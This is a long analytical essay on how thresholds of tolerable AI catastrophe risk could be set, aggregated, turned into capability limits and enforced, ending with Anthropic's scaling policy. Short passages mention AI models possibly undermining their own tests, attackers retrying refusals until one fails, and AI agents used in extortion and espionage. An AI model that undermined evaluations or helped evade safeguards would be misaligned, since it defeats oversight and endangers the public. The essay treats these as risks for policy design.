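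Public preferences also came last among nine ways of justifying a threshold, with a mean of −0.02. However, the statement was about "revealed preferences", Starr's method of looking at the risks people already run. Someone could reject that method and still support asking people what they want, as Fischhoff and Slovic did.

Even so, it is odd to favour panels that include affected people while ranking the public last, because a risk of extinction affects everybody. The respondents may have been thinking of narrower harms, such as discrimination against a particular group. They also came in roughly equal numbers from universities, government, business and civil society, where a panel would recruit its members. Their preference for panels over the general public is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence that panels would decide better.

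Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation on the OECD's website from July to October 2024, with six open-ended questions and 45 participants. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed consulting the public. The responses reflect the views of specialists more than those of ordinary people. Anyone could respond, but the organisers advertised the consultation through a blog post, email and LinkedIn, and the participants included Yoshua Bengio and several researchers who write about AI thresholds.

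Who sits on a panel would affect its decisions. Respondents from outside the private sector agreed strongly (1.33) that a company should notify an independent public body after its model exceeds a capability threshold, while private-sector respondents agreed only mildly (0.5). On whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, the first group averaged 0.70 and the second −0.08. The private-sector group was small, so these gaps are rough estimates.

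### What the participants are asked

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on another survey, in which 64% said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

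These answers show which direction people want to go in, but no one could derive a risk threshold from them. A person who wants AI to slow down might tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe or only one in a billion. None of these polls asked what probability of catastrophe people would accept, and no survey or citizens' assembly from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

Some experts have guessed how much extinction risk people would accept. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told PC Gamer that it would be closer to 1 in 100 million a year. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

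His starting point is much stricter than the American benchmark for nuclear reactors, a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. If we start from that benchmark instead and require extinction to be ten to a hundred times rarer, as he does, the limit falls between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. We can't infer from either range what limit people would choose if asked.

Asking them properly is difficult. A usable question has to specify the harm, the period and the activities it covers. Like Price's ceiling, a one-in-a-million chance of AI killing everyone means little until the pollster says whether it applies to each release or to the whole industry for a year. Even then, people may dismiss a risk described as "one in a million" but be appalled by the same risk described as an expected 8,000 deaths a year.

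The process should probably also offer a choice, since people accept options rather than risks in isolation. Suppose that waiting a year before releasing a model would cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Waiting would save 900 lives on average, but it would also delay a medicine that would have saved 500 people. Anyone who only counts expected deaths should wait. If the medicine would have saved 2,000 people, the same person should release the model, while someone who is especially averse to disasters might still wait. Varying the number of people the medicine would save shows how much weight people give to catastrophe, without asking them to distinguish between one in a million and one in a billion.

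### How the answers are combined

Suppose five people agree on the question and each give the highest annual probability of catastrophe they would tolerate: 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million, 1 in 10 million, and 1 in a billion. The group's limit depends almost entirely on the rule for combining their answers.

| Rule | Resulting annual limit |
|---|---|
| Mean | about 1 in 500 |
| Geometric mean (averages the powers of ten) | about 1 in 400,000 |
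| Median | 1 in a million |
| Strictest answer | 1 in a billion |

The mean allows two million times as much risk as the strictest answer. It is almost exactly the first person's answer divided by five, because the other four answers are too small to affect it much. If he alone changes his answer to 1 in 10, the mean rises to 1 in 50. A participant who wants a loose limit can therefore get one by exaggerating how much risk he would accept.

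Setting the threshold at the strictest answer gives every participant a veto. This has some appeal when the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, but it lets a single person forbid the technology by answering "zero".

The median is harder to manipulate, because it stays at one in a million even if the first person changes his answer to 1 in 10 or to certainty. The median is also the limit that majority rule would choose, assuming that everyone prefers limits closer to their own, since three of the five would vote against any looser or stricter limit.

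But the median is very sensitive to who takes part. If we add two company representatives who would both tolerate a risk of 1 in 100, the median moves from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Anyone who chooses the participants can therefore loosen the limit a hundredfold without persuading anybody.

The effect of these rules also depends on what the numbers mean. Forecasters estimating the chance of a catastrophe are all estimating the same thing, so averaging may cancel some of their errors. Tolerances have no true value for the group to get closer to. It therefore makes sense to combine forecasts and tolerances separately, using different rules.

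The choice of aggregation rule also matters for forecasts, because a minister could truthfully cite either the median or the mean as the view of the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

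When a panel votes on a yes-or-no decision, the result can depend on whether members vote on the decision itself or on each condition for it. Suppose a developer must halt if its model can help a novice build a biological weapon and the safeguards are inadequate. Of three panel members, Ann thinks both conditions hold, Ben thinks the model can help but the safeguards are adequate, and Carla thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the model can't help. If they vote on each condition, both pass by two to one and the developer must halt. If they vote directly on halting, only Ann is in favour, so the developer can continue. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A panel can't resolve it by gathering more evidence, so it should decide which vote counts before it sees a case.

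### Agreeing on a limit but not on the reasons

A large advantage of voting directly on the outcome is that people don't have to agree on the reasons for it. Cass Sunstein calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement. Judges, for example, often agree on how to decide a case while disagreeing about the underlying theory. Sunstein thinks a divided society depends on such agreements because they let people live under common rules without giving up their deepest convictions. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy, arguing that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers could cooperate on policies both wanted without first settling which problem matters more.

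People with different concerns about AI could support the same threshold without defining "existential catastrophe". One example is a rule that no developer may release a model that can give an untrained person expert-level help in making a pandemic pathogen, unless outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards block that help. People who fear extinction would support it because an engineered pandemic could be among the worst disasters in history. Campaigners against present harms might support it because they think companies should have to prove that their products are safe, as drug makers do. National-security officials would support it to keep weapons away from terrorists.

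People who fear extinction would mostly welcome a ban on training any model that could carry out AI research without human help, since such a model might improve itself beyond anyone's control. Many security officials would oppose the ban because a rival state might build such a model first. The campaigners might well divide, with some glad of any check on the companies and others annoyed that the harms they care about have been left out again. In this case the groups would have to discuss their reasons, because the model's extreme power is one group's reason for the ban and another group's reason against it.

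The three groups may disagree about how to apply even the first rule in an unforeseen case. If the developer never releases the pathogen model to the public but sells it to a military laboratory, the officials may be content while the others worry about theft or about who supervises the laboratory. The rule covers only release, and the groups never agreed on a purpose they could use to extend it.

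American opinion already has something of this pattern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own, yet 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development. Only 14% did not express support for the standards, so a majority of both groups must have supported them. But it is easier to agree that there should be standards than to agree on what they should be. Sunstein also describes agreements of this sort, in which people accept an abstract principle and leave its application open. The 1992 promise to prevent "dangerous" climate change was one example.

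The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and that thresholds should rest on explicit arguments (1.42). But they gave only mild and nearly equal support to three ways of arguing for a risk threshold: expert opinion (0.63), the limits used in other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). A panel might therefore agree on a number fairly quickly and then struggle to explain it.

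### Making the limit binding and revising it

A panel's limit binds nobody until someone with power adopts it. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 randomly chosen French citizens to propose climate policies, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". His government then dropped or weakened many of them. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion had no more formal power than the French one, but after it recommended reform in 2017, parliament put the question to a binding referendum, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

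A legislature could write the limit for AI into law, or require a regulator in advance to either adopt a panel's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. The surveyed experts wanted authorities to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), and they gave their highest score to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify them (1.56). For verification, they preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79).

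They were much less sure that exceeding a limit should trigger an automatic penalty. The mean response was exactly 0 on whether risk thresholds should be kept out of strict rules, such as "above this level, no release", because risk estimates are so unreliable. They agreed, however, that a developer should pause if its model crosses a red line (1.27). One arrangement consistent with both answers is to let risk estimates inform a decision that a named official has to defend, while a capability that testers can observe directly triggers a halt automatically.

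Any threshold will need revision, and the experts strongly agreed with updating thresholds periodically (1.47). But the pressure to revise a threshold will be greatest when a valuable model is about to exceed it. Fixed review dates would help, as would a rule that makes thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten.

For example, the panel of five might need three votes to tighten its limit of one in a million and four to loosen it. If the member in the middle starts to tolerate one in a thousand, three members want a looser limit, but the limit stays the same until a fourth agrees. The drawback is that a limit set too strictly at the start will also last longer.

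### Developers or regulators

AI companies have a reasonable claim to set the thresholds themselves, because their staff understand the models best, see the test results first, and can change a rule in a week. But that knowledge only helps with the factual part of the decision. An engineer who knows exactly how much a model helps a would-be terrorist has no special insight into how much of that risk other people should bear, and her employer makes money if the accepted level is high.

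The surveyed experts were very worried about such conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold (1.44). In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Companies could answer some of this by consulting outsiders. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% for how it decided what risk to tolerate. The assessors found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable, or had considered whether its level departed from the norms of other industries.

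Regulators have a better claim to decide for other people, because elected governments appoint them and courts can overrule them. The usual worry is capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. AI companies have far more money than any group representing the public, hold most of the data a regulator would need, and employ many of the experts. Capture is a serious problem, but it hardly supports leaving the decision to the companies, since the worry is that a captured regulator would decide as they would.

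A panel setting a safety threshold could take evidence from companies without giving them a vote, and its members could publish their reasons and declare their income. Tech Policy Press argues that cross-industry safety bodies don't necessarily count as independent when nearly all their money comes from frontier developers. These precautions limit a company's influence over the vote, but the panel would still depend on the company's account of its own model unless outsiders could test it.

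Regulators are also slow, as the long wait for nuclear safety goals showed. But people's tolerance for catastrophe probably doesn't change with each new model. A legislature or assembly could take a year to decide the tolerable level of risk, with a provisional limit in force from the start, and leave technical staff to adjust the capability thresholds every few weeks. This works only if the staff can judge fairly reliably which capabilities correspond to that level of risk. If they can't, they will be deciding how much risk to accept while appearing to make only technical adjustments.

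### Citizens and public consent

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to leaving the question to experts of any kind. They argue that the study of existential risk grew out of an unusual set of beliefs, including that the future's value lies in vast numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings and that losing that future outweighs almost anything else. Few people hold all these views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes this outlook, and a survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were male.

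They acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but argue that relying on only one such view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is right and the results affect everyone. They want researchers to find out what the public thinks through surveys and deliberation, and experts to give strong arguments before dismissing it. They also borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that random selection would be unlikely to produce. The stakeholder panels that experts favour would be elites in this sense.

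A citizens' assembly avoids that by choosing its members through a lottery, usually adjusted to match the population in age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts on different sides, question them, hold discussions in small groups and vote. The process can be short; Ireland's 99-member assembly dealt with abortion in five weekends over about five months.

The public might judge AI risk badly. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI causing human extinction, and comments that majority opinion may be a poor guide to reality here. People's answers can also seem inconsistent. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought extinction from AI likely but only 6% put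 AI among their top two issues. Opinion might also be volatile. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that public opinion is not volatile, at least on broader questions. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March despite the September panic. Voters who expect a disaster but give AI low priority may not be contradicting themselves either, since they may doubt that voting will prevent it.

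Forecasters could estimate the probability of extinction, and a citizens' assembly could decide how high a probability to accept and what to give up to reduce it. The citizens might be swayed by whoever chose the speakers, or be unable to think clearly about very small probabilities. But experts have no proven skill at deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept, and the AI companies' experts have a stake in the answer.

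An assembly needs to choose its members by lottery, because an open invitation attracts people who already care about the issue. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median attendee put the chance of AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to differences in wording and the two years between the surveys.

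A more demanding position is that nobody should proceed until the public has agreed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* reports that 800 people signed the statement, including Russell but not Amodei or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

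The statement avoids the combination problem because it requires no number. Its two conditions put the burden of proof on developers, much as Price recommends, and failing either one is enough to block development. Neither seems close to being met. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. The field has not reached a consensus on safety either, since its median member sees a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

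Critics can fairly ask who would certify that the conditions had been met. "Broad" and "strong" are as vague as "catastrophic", and a determined minority of scientists might withhold consensus for decades while people died of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Supporters can reply that disputes over a vague condition for lifting a ban tend to keep the ban in place, whereas disputes over a vague condition for imposing one tend to let the risky work continue. They could also make the conditions more exact, for example by requiring a referendum and a two-thirds vote of a named scientific body. Delay could still do harm, and how much would depend on how much good superintelligence would do and how much of that good less dangerous systems could do instead.

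### People without a vote

All these proposals struggle to represent people in other countries. If American voters accepted a one-in-a-million annual chance of AI killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000 a year, only about 340 of them American. The expert survey doesn't represent the rest of the world either, since 61% of the respondents who gave their location live in the United States, Britain or France.

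If each country sets its own limit, the loosest one largely determines the risk for everybody. Suppose the five tolerances in the earlier example belonged to five countries, and each country's developers took exactly the risk it allowed. The total risk would be slightly more than 1% a year, nearly all of it from the country that tolerates 1 in 100. The country that chose 1 in a billion would barely reduce its own risk by doing so.

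The surveyed experts wanted countries to set their thresholds in similar ways (1.14), but countries would need to agree on a rule for combining their views. Letting the strictest country decide would give every government a veto, and powerful states would probably refuse to join. Counting each person equally would give India and China far more votes than the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

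A worldwide citizens' assembly would at least show how much risk people outside the countries that host AI developers would accept. One with 100 members chosen by lottery met before the 2021 United Nations climate summit, though governments had no obligation to follow its advice. In the meantime, a host country could invite foreigners onto its panels or count foreign deaths equally when setting its risk threshold. Either would be a weak substitute for a vote, since the country could still ignore foreigners' views, but it would prevent the government from treating a risk to eight billion people as a domestic matter.

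## Turning a tolerated level of risk into a testable limit

Suppose a legislature decides that a single AI model may add at most a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a mass-casualty attack. The company deciding whether to release the model can't apply that limit directly, because no test of a model produces a probability of attack. Testers can find out whether a model helps people design a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Someone then has to work out how much help would push the risk past the limit.

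Koessler and colleagues describe a way of doing this, which comes down to five steps:

1. Choose the type of harm.
2. Choose the tolerated level of risk.
3. Map the pathways from a model's capabilities to the harm (a "risk model").
4. Find the capability at which the risk would exceed the tolerated level.
5. Attach safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

### Choosing the harm and the level

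The tolerated level makes sense only if people know which scenarios it covers. American launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total almost unchanged. Likewise, a limit on AI-assisted biological attacks alone should be stricter than a limit on all AI-assisted attacks.

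The period over which risk is measured also matters. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit a company's business cycle, but terrorists could need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a one-year limit might miss an attack that began with this year's model. They also suggest counting harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their services globally.

A regulator also has to decide how a harm must be connected to a model to count. At a minimum, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the model. That test alone would cover a huge number of remote effects, so the regulator might count only direct ones. The victims of a terrorist who used the model would then count, but workers who lost their jobs to it would not.

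Whoever sets the level faces three value trade-offs. The first is how to weigh harms against benefits. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefit, but an AI developer's revenue might reflect little of the value of a scientific discovery. The second is how far the cost of safeguards should justify a looser limit. The third is how to balance false alarms against missed dangers. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger safety margin if the harm is grave and irreversible.

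### A worked example

The following figures are all invented. The tolerated added risk of a mass-casualty attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. Experts expect one attempt a year, and a new model would raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by one percentage point. The added risk is then:

attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × share of misuse that gets past the safeguards

Without safeguards, the added risk is 1 × 0.01 × 1, or 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the tolerated level. Safeguards that stop 95% of misuse still leave a risk of 5 in 10,000 a year, five times the tolerated level. To meet the limit, the developer needs safeguards that stop at least 99% of misuse.

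| Misuse stopped | Added annual risk from this model | Largest permitted increase in an attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 95% | 5 in 10,000 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 percentage points |

The last column is the capability threshold in its ideal form. It depends on the safeguards, so a company that improves them can release a more capable model without raising the risk.

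Nobody can measure the figures in that column directly. Even with a harmless task, a trial would need more than 2,000 people per group to reliably detect a rise in success from 1% to 2%, and nobody can ask volunteers to attempt a real attack. Testers have to use substitutes, such as whether novices with access to the model complete a safe laboratory procedure. The risk model must then link success at the substitute task to success in an attack, and that link relies heavily on expert judgement.

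The safeguard figure has to be the share of attackers who fail to get help, which can be much lower than the share of dangerous requests the model refuses. If each request has an independent 99% chance of refusal, an attacker who makes 69 requests has about a 50% chance of getting at least one answer.

Other developers' models also affect the risk. If ten equally capable models each stop 99% of attackers, and their safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries all ten has almost a 10% chance of getting help. The annual risk is then close to 1 in 1,000, even though each developer has met its own limit.

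### Tenfold uncertainty in two inputs

Now suppose that both the number of attempts and the model's effect on each attempt could be ten times higher or lower than expected. There might be one attempt a decade or ten a year, and the model might raise the chance of success by 0.1 or 10 percentage points. With the 99% safeguards in place, the added risk could then be up to 100 times lower or higher than expected, ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

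At the bottom of that range, the developer could release the model with no safeguards and still meet the limit. At the top, an unprotected model would cause one extra successful attack a year on average, and the safeguards would have to stop 99.99% of misuse.

The two estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by the full factor of ten in the same direction unless their errors share a cause. If the errors are independent and the ranges express equal confidence, the combined range at that confidence is roughly a factor of 26 either way. The added risk could still be from about 4 in a million to 2,600 in a million, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model meets the limit. The calculation also ignores uncertainty in the 99% figure.

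### Using risk estimates without obeying them

Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because risk estimates are so unreliable. When a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The company might also have to run more thorough tests, perhaps with outside evaluators. Even if a risk estimate suggested that a capability threshold was too loose, the company could keep that threshold if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brought large benefits.

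That last freedom is risky because a company that wants to release a model will probably find more reasons to distrust a high estimate than a low one. Here too, making thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten would help.

Even rough estimates can reveal inconsistencies that capability thresholds hide. If a company states its limits for cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths, it can see whether it tolerates a hundred times more risk from one than from the other. To make these estimates, the company must also consider how likely the harm is. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, which can make thresholds too strict. In the worked example, if experts expected only one attempt a century, the model would meet the limit with no safeguards.

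### Broad thresholds and risk tiers

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend that thresholds cover eight categories of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Their first draft, in November 2024, dealt only with malicious use. They broadened it after workshop participants argued that the most likely harms would build up gradually as AI systems took over decisions in critical fields.

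Raman and colleagues' method starts with tests of what a model can do, alone and in combination with other models. Assessors compare the results with a suitable base case, to separate a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one, and estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harms would be. They add qualitative assessments where numbers are lacking, leave a safety margin, and consult a range of stakeholders on the proposed limit. This process produces recommended thresholds for particular outcomes, but leaves the final red lines to governments and developers. Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

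The scheme's breadth makes it harder to test. Its definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and people will disagree about which changes are unwelcome. No test of a single model could show that the model had met that part of the definition. The wider scope still gives governments a useful list of harms to watch for, but a capability threshold won't detect most of the gradual ones.

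The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to consider a more standardised scheme. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results, proposes sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm, perhaps from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and deciding in advance which safeguards each category requires. In its example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable.

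Assessors would use numerical estimates wherever possible. Cybersecurity is a good candidate for this because organisations already report incidents, and AI-assisted attacks on weak systems will probably come before attacks on well-defended ones. Where numerical estimates are impossible, assessors would compare events with a set of harmful scenarios. The top tier would mean that a full scenario had occurred, and lower tiers would mean that there were partial signs of one. Assessors would define tiers by capability alone only as a last resort.

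Each boundary would have a safety buffer that matches the likely measurement error and is larger in higher tiers. With a tenfold buffer, the developer in the worked example would have to show that its safeguards stopped 99.9% of misuse instead of 99%. A buffer covering the full hundredfold uncertainty would require 99.99%.

Caputo and colleagues discuss two ways of attaching safeguards to tiers. One is a risk budget, which lets the company choose any combination of measures that lowers the risk enough. The developer in the example could improve its safeguards from 95% to 99%, or keep them at 95% and remove enough dangerous biology from the training data to cut the model's effect from 1 percentage point to 0.2. Either would meet the limit, so the company could pick the cheaper option, and it would profit from inventing one that is cheaper still.

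Under the other approach, a regulator requires particular safeguards whatever they cost. This is less flexible, but Caputo and colleagues think it may be better while the science is immature or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. The example supports them, since a budget is only as reliable as the estimates in it. Some measures, such as protection against theft, probably belong in both systems, because a thief who copies a model can often remove its other safeguards. If attackers can always get around the safeguards, a very capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier no matter what its developer adds.

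### Bayesian networks

A more mathematical approach replaces the single multiplication in the worked example with a network of linked probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which engineers have applied to rare accidents such as ship collisions. Each node is a variable with several possible states, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. When there is new evidence about one node, a program updates the rest.

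Their example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They cite an experiment in which messages that an AI system had researched and written achieved a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. A tiny network can combine those two figures with some invented ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an attacker's model writes at the higher standard, and that an email filter lets through 40% of such messages but only 10% of ordinary ones. The chance that a message gets past the filter and the recipient clicks on it is:

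(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.54) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.12) = 11.4%

If tests then show that the model always writes at the higher standard, the figure rises to 21.6%. If defenders improve the filter so that it lets through only 10% of these messages, the figure falls to 5.4%. Analysts can also work backwards from a click, which under the original assumptions has a 95% chance of having come from one of the better messages.

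A full network would combine test results, reports on criminals' methods, records of past attacks and experts' estimates. It would calculate the probability that the risk has reached each of several levels, such as "high" or "intolerable", and show which change to a model or a defence would affect those probabilities most. Someone would still have to decide what probability of intolerable risk is too high.

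Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the difficulties. Their sample threshold includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", which is as vague as the company thresholds they criticise for words like "meaningful" and "significant". Security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products. Most importantly, there is no standard method for converting a test score into a probability, so the network still depends on experts' guesses, though it makes them explicit and consistent.

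In cybersecurity, analysts could check the guesses by giving a network the information available before a known attack and seeing whether it would have predicted the attack. Jackson and colleagues suggest two cases from 2025 for this test. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. In the other, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks.

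| Approach | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | A tolerated risk and a map of the pathways to harm | A capability threshold with safeguards attached |
| Raman and colleagues | Tests, base cases, estimates of likelihood and severity, stakeholders' views | Recommended thresholds for particular outcomes, with safety margins |
| Caputo and colleagues | Estimates of expected harm, or scenarios or capabilities where estimates fail | A risk tier and the safeguards it requires |
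| Jackson and colleagues | Test results, threat data, past incidents, expert estimates | The probability of crossing a threshold, and the factors that affect it most |

### Weak risk models and missed capabilities

All four approaches depend on knowing how a capability leads to harm, but this is poorly understood. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find little guidance on how to put test results into a risk model and little historical data on rare disasters. A single risk may also involve many interacting scenarios. An analyst who models one route to a biological attack and leaves out four others may produce a precise estimate that is far too low.

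The evidence on safeguards is also weak. Many are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. The difference between 95% and 99% determines the result of the worked example, but a developer may have no good way to tell which figure applies to its own product.

Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. Testers may give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than a determined user would. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one success. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that increasingly capable models might undermine the tests.

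The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI tries to allow for these errors by requiring a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to account for improvements in a model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users circumvent or switch off. A margin is a sensible response to errors of a known size, but nobody can tell how large it should be without knowing whether a test understates a capability by a factor of two or fifty.

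### Gaming the measures

A company under pressure to pass can influence the result in many ways. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, different people would each estimate how much a model helps with one stage: coming up with the idea, acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use or releasing it. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily aim for a particular total.

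This helps against an assessor who wants a certain answer, but it helps less against a company that chooses all the assessors. If each of the five estimates is 20% too low, their product is about a third of the true figure, even though no single estimate looks suspicious.

Outside assessors may be less independent than they seem. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early AI audits in which the developer often chose and paid the "external" auditor and decided what to examine. Sometimes the developer could also block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Auditors also need deeper access, because studies suggest that people who see only a model's outputs detect fewer of its risks. But developers worry that this access could expose their models to theft.

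Companies can game classification schemes in a different way, by describing a model so that it falls into a category with lighter duties or by designing it to stay just below a threshold. Combining several measures makes a threshold harder to game, but also harder to understand.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

The worked example used marginal risk, the amount a model adds to an existing risk. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for dangers such as cyberattacks, which happen without AI. They want people to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

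Whether the model passes depends on what the assessors compare it with. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, 2.9% with existing models and 3% with the new one. Compared with no AI, the new model adds one percentage point, and safeguards that stop 95% of misuse are too weak. Compared with existing models, it adds only a tenth of a point. The model then passes with the same safeguards, because the added risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, half the tolerated level.

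Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use many baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. When the baseline is the latest model, each release that adds risk raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases each add 10% to the risk left by the one before, the total grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. An attacker's 2% chance of success would become 5.2%, even though no release added more than 10%. If the 10% limit were measured against the original 2%, the second release would break it, because the total increase would be 21%.

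There is a reasonable argument for comparing a model with its competitors. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, withholding a second one may prevent very little harm. But every developer can make this argument about the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also count the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the rest to do so.

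A regulator could use both baselines for different purposes. Comparing a new model with existing ones shows how much difference blocking its release would make. Comparing the total risk with a fixed starting point shows how far it has risen, and when it has risen too far, the regulator could tighten the rules for every developer at once. But a fixed baseline is hard to establish retrospectively, because it requires estimating how often attackers would have succeeded before these models existed, and there may be almost no record of rare attacks.

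A stricter rule in European transport regulation requires that a new system introduce no more risk than existing ones. Under that rule, the risk per system would not rise even after ten successive releases. An AI developer could meet it only by improving its safeguards at least as fast as its models' dangerous capabilities grow.

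## How AI thresholds have been set and kept so far

AI companies have written thresholds for their own models since 2023, and by 2026 some models had reached them. For each threshold, we can ask who chose it, whether they wrote it down beforehand, whether it held when a model reached it, and whether they later moved it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic set its own limits in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The policy defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. If the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up with its models, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the wording quoted in PC Gamer's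 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic kept its level 3 commitment, although nobody could say for certain when a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models become available before such long trials finish. The company still activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and to comply it developed programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content.

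The pledge to pause never faced a comparable test, because Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone, and cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the company did not lower any existing safeguards.

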